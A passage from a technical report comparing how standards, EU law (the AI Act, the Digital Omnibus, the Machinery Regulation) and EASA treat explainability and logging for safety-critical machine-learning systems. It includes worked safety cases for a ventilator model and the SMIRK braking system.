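The car industry has gone further in writing requirements for AI safety. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, has a clause on conformity, and its later clauses set general requirements and list the documents a project has to produce. It extends two vehicle standards, ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. An unexpected miss by a pedestrian detector usually falls under ISO 21448, since nothing in the car has broken.

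PAS 8800 adapts the general framework of TR 5469 to vehicles. It does not adopt TR 5469's classes and usage levels as labels, but it notes that AI for which ISO 26262 is sufficient matches Class I, and that its guidance covers AI in roles matching levels A1, A2 and C. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly for it to give detailed process or product requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. It concentrates instead on principles for building an assurance argument specific to each project.

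The headings in PAS 8800 mention categories of evidence, quantitative targets, qualitative arguments and safety analysis based on test results, but not explanation, interpretability or transparency. A car maker that wanted to use saliency maps would have to fit them into this structure, presumably as qualitative evidence alongside measured performance, and justify their weight in its own argument. A separate clause covers confidence in the software tools that support the AI safety life cycle, and would be a natural place to consider whether the tool that draws the maps works correctly.

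The IET guidance is advisory and states that following it may not be enough to comply with the law, but it recommends more explanation than TR 5469 does. For global explanation, its section on algorithms says developers should ensure that they can explain the algorithm's general behaviour and relate it to real-world models of what it should do and to expectations of safe behaviour. For local explanation, they should thoroughly understand what a particular output should be and why it occurred. When choosing an algorithm, they should also consider how well it supports the analysis of incidents and weaknesses.

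Read strictly, the local demand would exclude the camera network, because nobody thoroughly understands why a network with millions of parameters missed one worker on one morning. In its section on hazards, the IET asks for a mechanism that keeps the output within safe limits, because people find it hard to understand why AI behaves as it does. In the robot cell, the laser scanner is such a mechanism if it can stop the arm even at full speed. The IET does not say how far such a limit excuses a developer from explaining the outputs inside it. The most workable reading is that the safety case can rest on a strong independent limit, and explanation then serves mainly to improve the model and investigate failures.

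The IET's advice for operators is different. Supervisors should have a mental model of the machine that they can understand, and should receive adequate information in time to keep the system safe. Warnings should require minimal understanding of how the AI processes data. An attribution is nearly the opposite, because it describes that processing. If the camera fails, a message reading "Camera unreliable, keep out of the cell" would follow the IET's advice better than a heat map, although it explains nothing about the network. The IET also advises designers to consider whether people can understand the effects of a proposed decision in time to prevent harm. They cannot when an arm has to slow within half a second, so an explanation to the operator could not be part of that safety function.

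The table compares the documents. For TS 22440 and PAS 8800, the entries on explanation reflect their public scopes and headings.

| Document | Status | Demand for explanation | Weight it lets explanation carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 | Technical report, January 2024; informs only | Include explainability in the evaluation and document the model's interpretability; no pass mark | Help with debugging, data checks, verification, audits and incident analysis; partial insight does not justify safe behaviour; complete explanation could in theory lead to Class I |
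| TS 22440 | Technical specification in three parts, with requirements in part 1; part 3 was a committee draft in April 2026 | None named | None stated |
| TS 6254 | Technical specification, September 2025; describes methods and gives guidance | Choose methods to suit the stakeholder and life-cycle stage; no required level | No weight in a safety argument; the draft names safety as one goal of developers |
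| PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification for road vehicles, December 2024; sets requirements | None named | Depends on the project's own assurance argument |
| IET guidance | Professional advice, 2024; not binding | Explain general behaviour and understand why individual outputs occur | Supports assurance of the algorithm, alongside a mechanism that keeps outputs within safe limits |

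## What law and aviation regulators require

A company must meet EU law to sell a robot cell in the European Union, whereas following a technical report is voluntary. Two laws determine most of what the cell's camera network must record and explain. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets rules for AI across industries. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers the safety of machines with or without AI. In July 2026, a third law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the "Digital Omnibus on AI", delayed the AI Act's main duties and stopped them from applying directly to machinery.

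### Which safety components count as high-risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(2) covers uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Systems in this group are often called stand-alone systems. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under one of the safety laws in Annex I. It applies only if the product must pass a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it before sale.

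The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. For products in Section B, such as aircraft and trains, very little of the Act applies directly, and the EU writes AI requirements into the sector's own rules instead. Machinery has moved from Section A to Section B. If a chemical plant uses the same kind of network on a pressure vessel and on a palletising robot, the requirements for the two uses are therefore in different laws.

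The Omnibus also redefined "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Union excluded AI that serves only non-safety aspects of convenience, performance, automation or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A supplier of the robot cell might describe the camera as a productivity feature, because slowing the arm early avoids emergency stops. That description might keep the network outside the legal definition of a safety component, but only if the laser scanner is enough on its own, the same condition that separates levels C and A1 in TR 5469. Otherwise the description makes no difference, since failing to detect a person could injure someone. The legal definition is wider than the TR 5469 levels in one respect, because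 a camera sold as protection for workers is a safety component by purpose even if the scanner would have been enough.

### Logging, interpretation, oversight and accuracy

Articles 12 to 15 of the AI Act contain the requirements closest to explanation. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the neighbouring articles on data and technical documentation but did not change these four, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

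Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system presents a risk, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, which in the robot cell is the factory. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 12 does not mention explanation or interpretation. A file with the time, the network's score and the command sent to the arm could well comply, but nobody could compute a saliency map after an accident unless the camera frame had also been saved.

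Article 13 is where the Act calls for interpretable output. A system has to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover, among other things:

- the accuracy that deployers can expect, with the metrics behind it
- foreseeable circumstances that could lead to risks to health or safety
- where applicable, the system's capability to provide information relevant to explaining its output
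- where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output
- the technical measures that make interpretation easier for the people who oversee the system

The third item mentions explanation, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system can produce explanations has to describe that capability, but the item does not require providers to add it.

Article 14 requires that the people assigned to oversee the system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". A supervisor can switch the cell off when the camera behaves oddly, but she cannot approve each detection, because the arm has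 to slow within half a second.

Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It does not require explanations, so a provider could meet it with test results and a laser scanner.

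In these articles, interpreting an output is less demanding than explaining it. To interpret "person, 0.62" on her panel, the operator needs to know that the arm slows above 0.5, that crouching lowers the score, and that the network is unreliable in low sun. She doesn't need to know which pixels produced the number. An opaque network with good instructions could therefore comply, and the Act does not require an interpretable model or any particular explanation method.

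The word "correctly" in Article 14 is the closest these articles come to a test of an explanation, but it applies to the reader's understanding of the output. A faithful heat map would therefore count against the provider if operators misread it, while an unfaithful one might pass if they still judged correctly whether somebody was in the zone. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include an assessment of the measures needed to help deployers interpret outputs. An assessor can question that assessment, but the annex sets no threshold for faithfulness and does not require an experiment with operators.

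For Section A products, Annex VII also gives notified bodies, the outside assessors that governments designate, access that has little to do with explanation. They can examine the training and test data, demand more evidence, or run tests themselves. If all other reasonable means of checking have failed, they can ask for the trained model and its parameters. The Omnibus keeps these powers.

Article 86 of the Act grants a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but it would not help a worker struck by the arm. The right covers decisions based on the stand-alone systems in Annex III, such as those used in hiring, and excludes safety components of critical infrastructure.

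Providers were supposed to get the missing detail from harmonised standards. A product that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement, provided the European Commission has published a reference to the standard. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, have draft standards on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) and on accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2). In July 2026 the European Union still gave delayed standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

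Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. For high-risk AI in Section A, Article 43(3) allows self-assessment only if standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission, also cover all the AI requirements. If the logging standard is still missing when the duties begin, and no common specification covers logging, manufacturers that could otherwise have assessed their own products will need an outside assessor, which could be expensive.

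### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Stand-alone high-risk systems must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those in the product sectors of Annex I from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

The law also has a grace period. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the duties begin can keep selling identical units without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. This could discourage manufacturers from fixing faults. Suppose a team finds from saliency maps that a network on a lift door depends on orange vests, and retrains it. If the retraining counts as a significant change, the improved model must meet every high-risk requirement, while the faulty one could have stayed on sale. The recital on the grace period doesn't address retraining.

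Machinery changed more than the other product groups. For high-risk AI in Section B products, the AI Act now contributes little beyond the classification rule in Article 6(1), provisions on real-world testing, and the articles that amend other laws. Articles 12 to 15 do not apply directly to the robot cell, but the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that a law empowers it to adopt. These must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, and must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, describes the Machinery Regulation as the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

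The European Union justifies the move by the specific nature of the machinery sector and the risk that the two laws would overlap. Machine builders already assess hazards, prepare a technical file and, for some products, hire a notified body. With AI requirements in the same annex as those on guards and emergency stops, the builder of the robot cell can treat a failure to detect a worker like any other hazard. Until the machinery sector has its own AI standards, builders can gain the presumption of conformity by following the AI Act's standards.

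Recital 37 of the Omnibus weakens the overlap argument by stating that the AI Act complements the product laws in Annex I "without duplicating them". If so, moving machinery out of Section A saves less work than recital 42 suggests, and better guidance on combining the two assessments might have been enough. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must publish such guidance for the products remaining in Section A.

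Nobody yet knows what the new requirements will be. A delegated act has to "reflect" the AI Act's requirements and ensure a consistent level of protection, which leaves the Commission room for choice. It could copy the AI Act's sentence about interpreting output or reduce it to a line about warning lights. The Parliament or the Council can block the delegated act within two months, extendable by another two, but neither can amend it.

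The Omnibus also leaves Article 26 of the AI Act off the list of articles that the delegated acts must reflect. Article 26 requires deployers, such as factories, to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs. The Machinery Regulation mainly covers what manufacturers put on the market, so the omission is understandable, and employers have duties under workplace safety law. But a factory can still fail to assign anyone to read the explanations on the operator's panel, even if the supplier has made them excellent.

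### What machines must record from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, about a year and a half before the deadline for the delegated acts. Its Annex III, which is separate from Annex III of the AI Act, already contains requirements written with machine learning in mind.

Some of these requirements apply to every control system. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazard, including while the machine is learning. The control system must also enable a log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after the machine goes on sale. The log covers the five years after each upload and serves only to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request.

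Section 1.2.1 then adds three requirements for machines that work with some autonomy and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic":

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must enable the recording of data on the safety-related decision-making process of software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for one year after collection. Again, the record serves only to demonstrate conformity to an authority on request.
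- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays inherently safe.

The recording duty is the most specific logging rule for industrial AI in either law, but the European Union does not define "data on the safety related decision-making process". A camera running continuously at 30 frames a second takes about 946 million frames a year. Storing a time and a score for each frame, at 16 bytes, would take about 15 gigabytes, while storing each picture at 100 kilobytes would take about 95 terabytes. The manufacturer will prefer to store only times and scores, and the wording doesn't clearly exclude this. An investigator could then establish that the network scored a worker at 0.31 but couldn't find out why.

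To compute an explanation after the accident, the investigator would need the frame, the version of the network that was running, and its weights. The five-year log identifies the version, but it is up to the manufacturer to keep the old weights and to store frames around each slowdown or scanner stop. Frames from a scanner stop with no earlier detection by the camera are the most valuable, because they may show a worker whom the network missed.

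The section of Annex III on ergonomics comes closest to imposing a duty to explain. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". A panel that displays "Slowing down: person near pallets" would probably meet this requirement. The stated reason justifies slowing down, but the network could have responded to a jacket. Annex III does not require the manufacturer to show that the stated reason was the actual cause.

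How much of this applies to the robot cell depends on whether a network that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving. Cristal Standards (2025), whose website gives advice on machinery compliance, argues that it does, because the unpredictability that concerns regulators comes from training, whether or not learning continues afterwards. The wording of Annex III seems to fit a narrower reading better, in which only networks that keep learning count. It refers to the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after it goes on the market and to a "learning phase" during which the machine might change its own settings, and a frozen network has neither. But the narrower reading would exempt most of the networks that an assessor would currently accept, since TR 5469 allows learning in operation only for AI that cannot affect safety.

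The answer also determines whether an outside assessor must check the cell. According to the European Parliament's summary, third-party assessment is compulsory for self-evolving safety components that use machine learning, and for machines with such systems built in. Ordinary devices for detecting people are in a different part of the list, and their manufacturers can assess their own products if they follow suitable harmonised standards. A supplier who relies on the narrow reading might therefore have no outside assessor, and could argue that the network isn't high-risk under the AI Act because the product doesn't require third-party assessment. That argument is doubtful, since Article 43(3) of the Act implies that some high-risk products allow self-assessment. A cautious supplier would keep the one-year record and hire an outside assessor.

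### Aviation

Aviation was in Section B from the beginning. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components. This wording is weaker than the duty to reflect those requirements in machinery law. In practice, aviation is well ahead because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started early.

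Two reports that EASA wrote with Daedalean, a Swiss developer of camera-based flight systems, laid the groundwork in 2020 and 2021 by proposing *learning assurance*, a development process for neural networks. Conventional aviation software development follows a V-shaped process, in which developers refine requirements down one side and match tests to them up the other. The reports turned the V into a W by adding steps for managing the data, training the model, verifying the trained model, and verifying it again after transferring it to the aircraft's hardware. The second report extended the work to explainability and system safety assessment.

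In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) classifies AI systems by their relationship to the human user.

| Level | Relationship to the user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions | Sorting sensor recordings for a yearly trend study |
| 1 | Supports the user's perception, analysis or decisions | A display that marks nearby aircraft for the pilot |
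| 2 | Takes automatic decisions or actions under human oversight | Steering towards a runway while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | A cargo drone that chooses its own landing site |

TR 5469's usage levels describe how far safety depends on the AI, while EASA's levels describe how much authority the AI has. EASA considers the safety impact separately, so a Level 1 traffic display can still be critical if the pilot has no other way of seeing nearby aircraft.

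EASA published its first proposal for rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Its summary page describes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and EASA expects these specifications to maintain the current level of safety. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and the consultation period was three months, according to *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (Unmanned Airspace). In *Navigating the Runway* (Halldale), EASA says that it will initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be and that safety-related AI may not learn in operation. Developers would retrain offline and release each update through a controlled process. Pilots and inspectors would therefore work with a fixed model, which makes it more likely that an explanation tested before approval still holds a year later.

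Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response* reports that EASA's proposal includes requirements for "operational explainability". EASA told the magazine that explainability and human-centred design help operators understand a system's limitations and intervene safely. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, describes more fully who needs an explanation, when and in how much detail. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking build on Issue 02.

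In its concept paper, EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. One of them, "development and post-ops" explainability, is for engineers, authorities and accident investigators, who work before or after the flight and can use technical detail about the model. The developer has to identify these people, describe what each group needs and choose suitable methods. Explanations after a flight also depend on recorded data, so the same objectives include recording.

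Operational explainability is for the people using the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. The developer decides how abstract each explanation should be based on the task, the situation and the user's expertise, and when to present it based on the task's urgency. On final approach, a pilot supervising a runway-detection system might see only "Runway lock uncertain: glare". She could ask for more detail at cruising altitude, and an engineer could examine saliency maps for the same frames after landing. The robot cell's operator, assessor and investigator have similar needs, but neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation distinguishes them as clearly.

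The concept paper also sets an objective for the developer to ensure that the explanation for each output is valid, which goes further than either EU law. It treats the explanation as a function that can itself fail, so if the pilot's display shows "glare" as the explanation, the developer needs evidence that glare was the problem. But the paper is guidance, and it doesn't specify a test for meeting this objective. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), points out that EASA sets objectives for learning assurance without regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for reaching them. Developers of explanations have the same difficulty, since they need to choose and defend their own measure of validity.

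The concept paper separates explainability from learning assurance. Good explanations do not replace the evidence about data, training, generalisation and robustness needed to show that the model performs its function. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. It told Halldale that black-box systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use, and that AI should meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. Read literally, this would exclude most neural networks that process camera images, however well they performed in tests. EASA's approach would allow some of them, with limits on what they control.

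On 3 June 2026 EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. EASA (2026) extended the guidance to Level 3 and to two more techniques: reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. At Level 3 the user may be remote or absent. Without a pilot, nearly all the remaining need for explanations is among developers, authorities and investigators.

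The first NPA does not directly affect existing certification rules. EASA planned a second NPA for 2026 to connect the general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation. EASA's list of recent deliverables, prepared for its September 2026 conference paper, includes the first NPA and Issue 03 but not a second NPA. Developers can therefore see in detail what EASA is likely to ask for, but they have no finished rule to certify against.

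The industry's own process standard is also unfinished. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are jointly drafting it as ED-324/ARP6983, with a listed target date of 31 December 2026. It is meant to give developers an agreed process for developing aeronautical products with machine learning and getting them approved, much as existing standards do for conventional aviation software. If regulators accept it, it could supply some of the methods that EASA's objectives leave unspecified.

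### Logs, explanations and evidence that they are right

Laws and aviation regulators can require three separate things of a developer: a log, an explanation, and evidence that supports the explanation. Their requirements differ most on the evidence.

| Regime | Start | Log | Explanation | Evidence that the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, stand-alone systems and Section A products | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Automatic event log, kept for at least six months | Output that deployers can interpret; a description of any explanation capability | None specified; overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly |
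| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Software versions for five years; safety decision data for one year if the machine is self-evolving | Where relevant, what a self-evolving machine will do and why | None specified |
| AI requirements added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 | To reflect the AI Act | To reflect the AI Act | Unknown |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024 | Data needed for explanations after operation | Suited to the recipient, the moment and the task | The developer should ensure validity; no prescribed method |

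A log is the easiest of the three to enforce because an inspector can request a past month's file and see whether it exists. The inspector can also check that a panel displays a reason, but needs technical help to find out whether the reason is true. This probably explains why both EU laws are more exact about retention periods than about the quality of explanations. A supplier could therefore comply by storing scores for a year and displaying a plausible message that nobody has tested.

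EASA gives a principle for deciding when such testing is necessary, in a passage about AI-based tools used by aviation organisations. A tool may not need qualification, meaning formal evidence that it works, if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. EASA does not apply this principle to explanation methods, but it suits them well. A saliency map that only helps a team choose which workers to photograph might need no qualification, because tests on the new pictures verify the result. A map offered as evidence in the safety case would need it.

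## Worked hazard analyses and safety cases that use explanations

When a developer offers an explanation as safety evidence, someone must decide which claim it supports and what else that claim needs. Jia and colleagues did this for their ventilator model, placing each explanation in a safety argument. A useful contrast is a Swedish team's comparable argument for an emergency-braking system whose models do not explain their outputs.

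### The ventilator model

A patient on invasive ventilation breathes through a tube in the windpipe. If staff remove the tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, but leaving it in too long risks complications such as pneumonia. Jia and colleagues consider a model that uses 25 features from intensive-care records, such as heart rate and ventilator mode, to predict whether the patient will be ready for tube removal within the next hour. Their single safety requirement for the model is that this prediction is timely.

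To choose a type of model, the team first scored six candidates by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a model that separates the two groups of patients perfectly. A convolutional neural network reached 0.923. Logistic regression, which a clinician can read directly, reached 0.827, and a decision tree reached 0.808. The team chose the network and accepted that they would have to explain it after training. However, AUC covers every decision threshold, while a ward would use only one. Comparing how often each model recommended removing the tube too early at that threshold would have been closer to the safety requirement.

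During training, Jia and colleagues used an explanation method to help check for a problem with the data. Some patients had come off the ventilator but needed the breathing tube back within 48 hours, possibly because staff had removed it too soon. A model trained on these patients might learn to recommend removing the tube too early. The researchers trained one network with these patients and one without, and overall accuracy changed only slightly. They then picked a test patient on whom the networks disagreed. This patient needed to stay on the ventilator, and only the network trained without the failed removals predicted that.

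To find out which training patients had pushed the other network towards its mistake, the team could have deleted each one in turn and retrained. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Let $z$ be a training patient, $z_{\text{test}}$ the test patient, $L$ the loss (the measure of error) and $\hat\theta$ the trained parameters. Giving $z$ slightly more weight changes the loss on the test patient at the rate

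$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The last factor measures how strongly $z$ pulls on the parameters. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse converts that pull into the parameter shift that retraining would produce. The first factor converts the shift into a change in the test patient's error. A positive result means the training patient made the prediction worse.

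Three of the 15 most harmful training patients were failed removals. Among the most influential failed removals, more were harmful than helpful, so the team left this group out of the training data. The evidence for that decision is weak because it comes from one test patient, and if failed removals made up a fifth of the training data, about three of any 15 patients would be failed removals by chance. The ward will also keep admitting patients like these, so the test data should include them. But the method helped the team find a specific group of records and a question that clinicians could discuss.

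Jia and colleagues used DeepLIFT for validation. This attribution method compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input and traces the differences back to the input features, which avoids the saturation problem of plain gradients. Averaged over the dataset, the most important feature was the patient's level of sedation, followed by the oxygen fraction, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero. Clinicians and a published weaning checklist supported this ranking.

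That agreement is useful, because a high score for ethnicity would have been a reason to stop. But the scores depend on the reference input, and the team set every feature in it to the lowest value in the data, a combination no real patient would have. An average can also hide a strong effect in a small group of patients. The check is most convincing when clinicians write down their expected ranking first, because people easily find reasons to approve a ranking they have already seen.

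The last method, DiCE, generates counterfactuals. The team applied it to the record of a 78-year-old woman whom the model scored at 0.93. Any score above 0.5 means staying on the ventilator. DiCE found three altered versions of her record that the model would classify as ready to come off it. Two changed five features and one changed nine. All three lowered the same pressure setting from 10 to 5, added a successful breathing trial and changed the ventilator mode.

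Jia and colleagues treat the minimum of five changes as a sign of robustness for this patient, and say that many more patients would be needed to show robustness for the model. Five is the smallest number of changes that DiCE's search found, so a smaller number may exist. A model can also be right to change its prediction after a small change. For example, a patient who passes a breathing trial may well be ready, and a model that changed its prediction for that reason alone could be right.

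### Where the explanations sit in the argument

The top claim of the safety argument is that the model meets the requirement for timely removal. Below it, Jia and colleagues argue over each stage of development. They refer to six pieces of evidence, and three of them are explanations:

- The influence scores support the claim that the choice of trained model respects the safety requirement.
- The feature ranking supports the claim that the model relies on clinically valid factors.
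- The counterfactuals support the claim of robustness.

Model performance has its own branch, with the AUC as evidence. The claims about data quality and correct software have no evidence yet, and the diagram marks them as incomplete.

The feature ranking and the counterfactuals each come with a claim that the explanation method was a reasonable choice. Other developers should copy this, because it lets an assessor challenge the method as well as the result. Here, the support for these claims is a written justification for choosing DeepLIFT and DiCE. An experiment showing that the methods are faithful to this network would be much stronger support.

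Jia and colleagues give several reasons why explanations are not enough. Researchers have no agreed way to evaluate explanation methods. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, both saliency methods, passed the tests in one study, but a second study rated only Grad-CAM highly. The team also cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, since a completely faithful one could replace the model. Finally, an explanation describes what the model does, and a clinician still has to judge whether the model should do it. The team would expect further evidence before deployment, often including clinical trials. No hospital had used the model when they published.

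### What carries over to a factory

The approach should transfer best to models whose inputs are a few dozen named sensors. A process engineer can review a ranking of pressures, temperatures and flow rates much as a clinician reviews a ranking of vital signs, and can often check it against physics as well as professional opinion. If the day of the week ranked highest in a model that predicts compressor failure, the engineer would know to look for a shift pattern in the data.

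The camera network in the robot cell is a harder case because its inputs are pixels, and no checklist states how important a given pixel should be. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the highlighted regions of a saliency map may not match concepts that are meaningful to people, and suggest concept methods such as TCAV for images. Counterfactuals are also harder to interpret for images, because a few changed pixels may amount to an adversarial example that no real camera would record, whereas an engineer can picture the situation that five changed sensor readings describe. Influence functions transfer more easily, since a mislabelled photograph can cause errors in a network just as a misleading patient record can.

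The ventilator model also only advises clinicians, who have time to disagree with it. Expert judgement can therefore catch some errors in its individual predictions as well as in its design. The arm must slow within half a second, so experts can judge only the design, and more of the assurance has to come from tests.

### AMLAS

Safety engineers at the University of York wrote AMLAS, a general method for arguments of this kind. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out its six stages. At each stage, developers produce specified documents and fit them into a ready-made argument pattern in Goal Structuring Notation. The method mainly covers models that learn from labelled data before deployment. The middle column of the table shows the stages applied to the robot cell.

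| Stage | Evidence for the camera network | Place for explanation in AMLAS |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which safety requirement falls to the network, given what the scanner already does | None directly, but developers should consider automation bias in the people who oversee the system |
| 2. Requirements | Maximum miss rates, in stated lighting and for stated postures | Interpretability can be a safety requirement if developers link it to a safety outcome |
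| 3. Data | Relevant, complete, accurate and balanced pictures | None named |
| 4. Learning | A log of design decisions and internal test results | A readable model may be the better choice for data with few features |
| 5. Verification | Tests on pictures that the developers have never seen, or formal proof | Experts may evaluate explanations where interpretability is a safety-related property |
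| 6. Deployment | Tests in the cell, monitoring and a log of erroneous behaviour | None named, though the system must monitor the model's internal states |

AMLAS always requires developers to set safety requirements for performance and robustness, but it mentions interpretability only in notes, examples and an optional branch of one argument pattern. A developer can therefore complete all six stages without explaining any of the model's outputs. The condition attached to the optional branch is sensible. It would exclude "The network shall be interpretable" as a safety requirement but could allow "The operator shall be able to tell a detected person from a camera fault before restarting the arm", because the team can trace the latter to an injury and test it.

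One AMLAS example is a system that produces a map of the retina and uses it to diagnose eye disease. The map serves as an explanation, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest showing it to clinicians without the diagnosis to check that they can interpret it. This check does not test whether the diagnosis is correct.

Other work gives explanation more prominence. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by a group from aviation, rail and car companies and research institutes, lists explainability among seven main challenges for certification. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) gives interpretability its own argument pattern. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, part of York's online guidance, points out that the purpose of explanation varies by project. One team may need to explain accidents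 afterwards for legal reasons, while another cannot tolerate any accident and needs to predict what the model will do. A safety case should state which purpose its explanations serve, since a stored explanation of one frame may help explain an accident but be nearly useless for predicting the model's behaviour.

### SMIRK, a case without model explanations

SMIRK is an emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its full safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, which they believe is the first complete use of AMLAS by people other than its inventors. A radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A camera network then checks whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network, the out-of-distribution monitor, rejects images unlike the training data, and a rule engine checks basic plausibility.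 If the object passes every check, the car brakes.

The team's hazard analysis identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for something that is not a pedestrian. The second can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. To keep the work manageable, the team restricted the operational design domain to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic, but the safety case still needed 34 documents.

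The claims about data rest on generated scenes, 4,928 with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and pyramids. The team used different figures for training and for final verification, and engineers who had not developed the model ran the verification. A detection counted as correct if the predicted box and the true box overlapped by at least half of their combined area. The results on the verification images were:

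| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The network exceeded the limit on false detections until the team added the monitor, but the monitor also increased misses within 50 metres from 165 images to 2,927. Borg and colleagues also simulated 25 encounters with pedestrians. The car braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked in another 13 simulated encounters with simple shapes.

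None of this work uses explanation methods. Borg and colleagues state that SMIRK's models do not actively explain their outputs. They value interpretability mainly for the assessor who reads the safety case. For example, they chose the simple overlap measure over more elaborate ones partly because it is easier to understand.

The published figures also show where an explanation would have been useful. Of the 2,762 misses the monitor added, 2,546 (92%) involved the only adult man in the verification data, a construction worker. The three adults in the monitor's training data wore casual or business clothes, so it may have rejected him for his work clothes. The paper, however, singles out children as the most difficult group. He appears in about a third of the verification images, which implies a miss rate of roughly 8% for him within 50 metres. That is above the 7% limit, which the system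 met only on average across all pedestrians. The car braked in all four simulated encounters with him, but the monitor never re-evaluates an object it has rejected, so one wrong rejection could prevent braking for the rest of an encounter.

The team could test the suspicion about clothing with a simple map of the monitor's reconstruction errors. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and it rejects images that it reconstructs badly. Its score is an average of the errors over all pixels, so the map would show exactly which parts of the image raised the score. If the worker's jacket stood out, the team could add people in work clothes to the training data and repeat the test.

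SMIRK is evidence that a team can complete a safety case for a camera-based neural network using only data, tests and a monitor. It is weaker evidence that such a case is good enough for a real road, because every image came from the simulator, the backgrounds were almost empty, and the team warns against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### Newer work, and the limits of case reports

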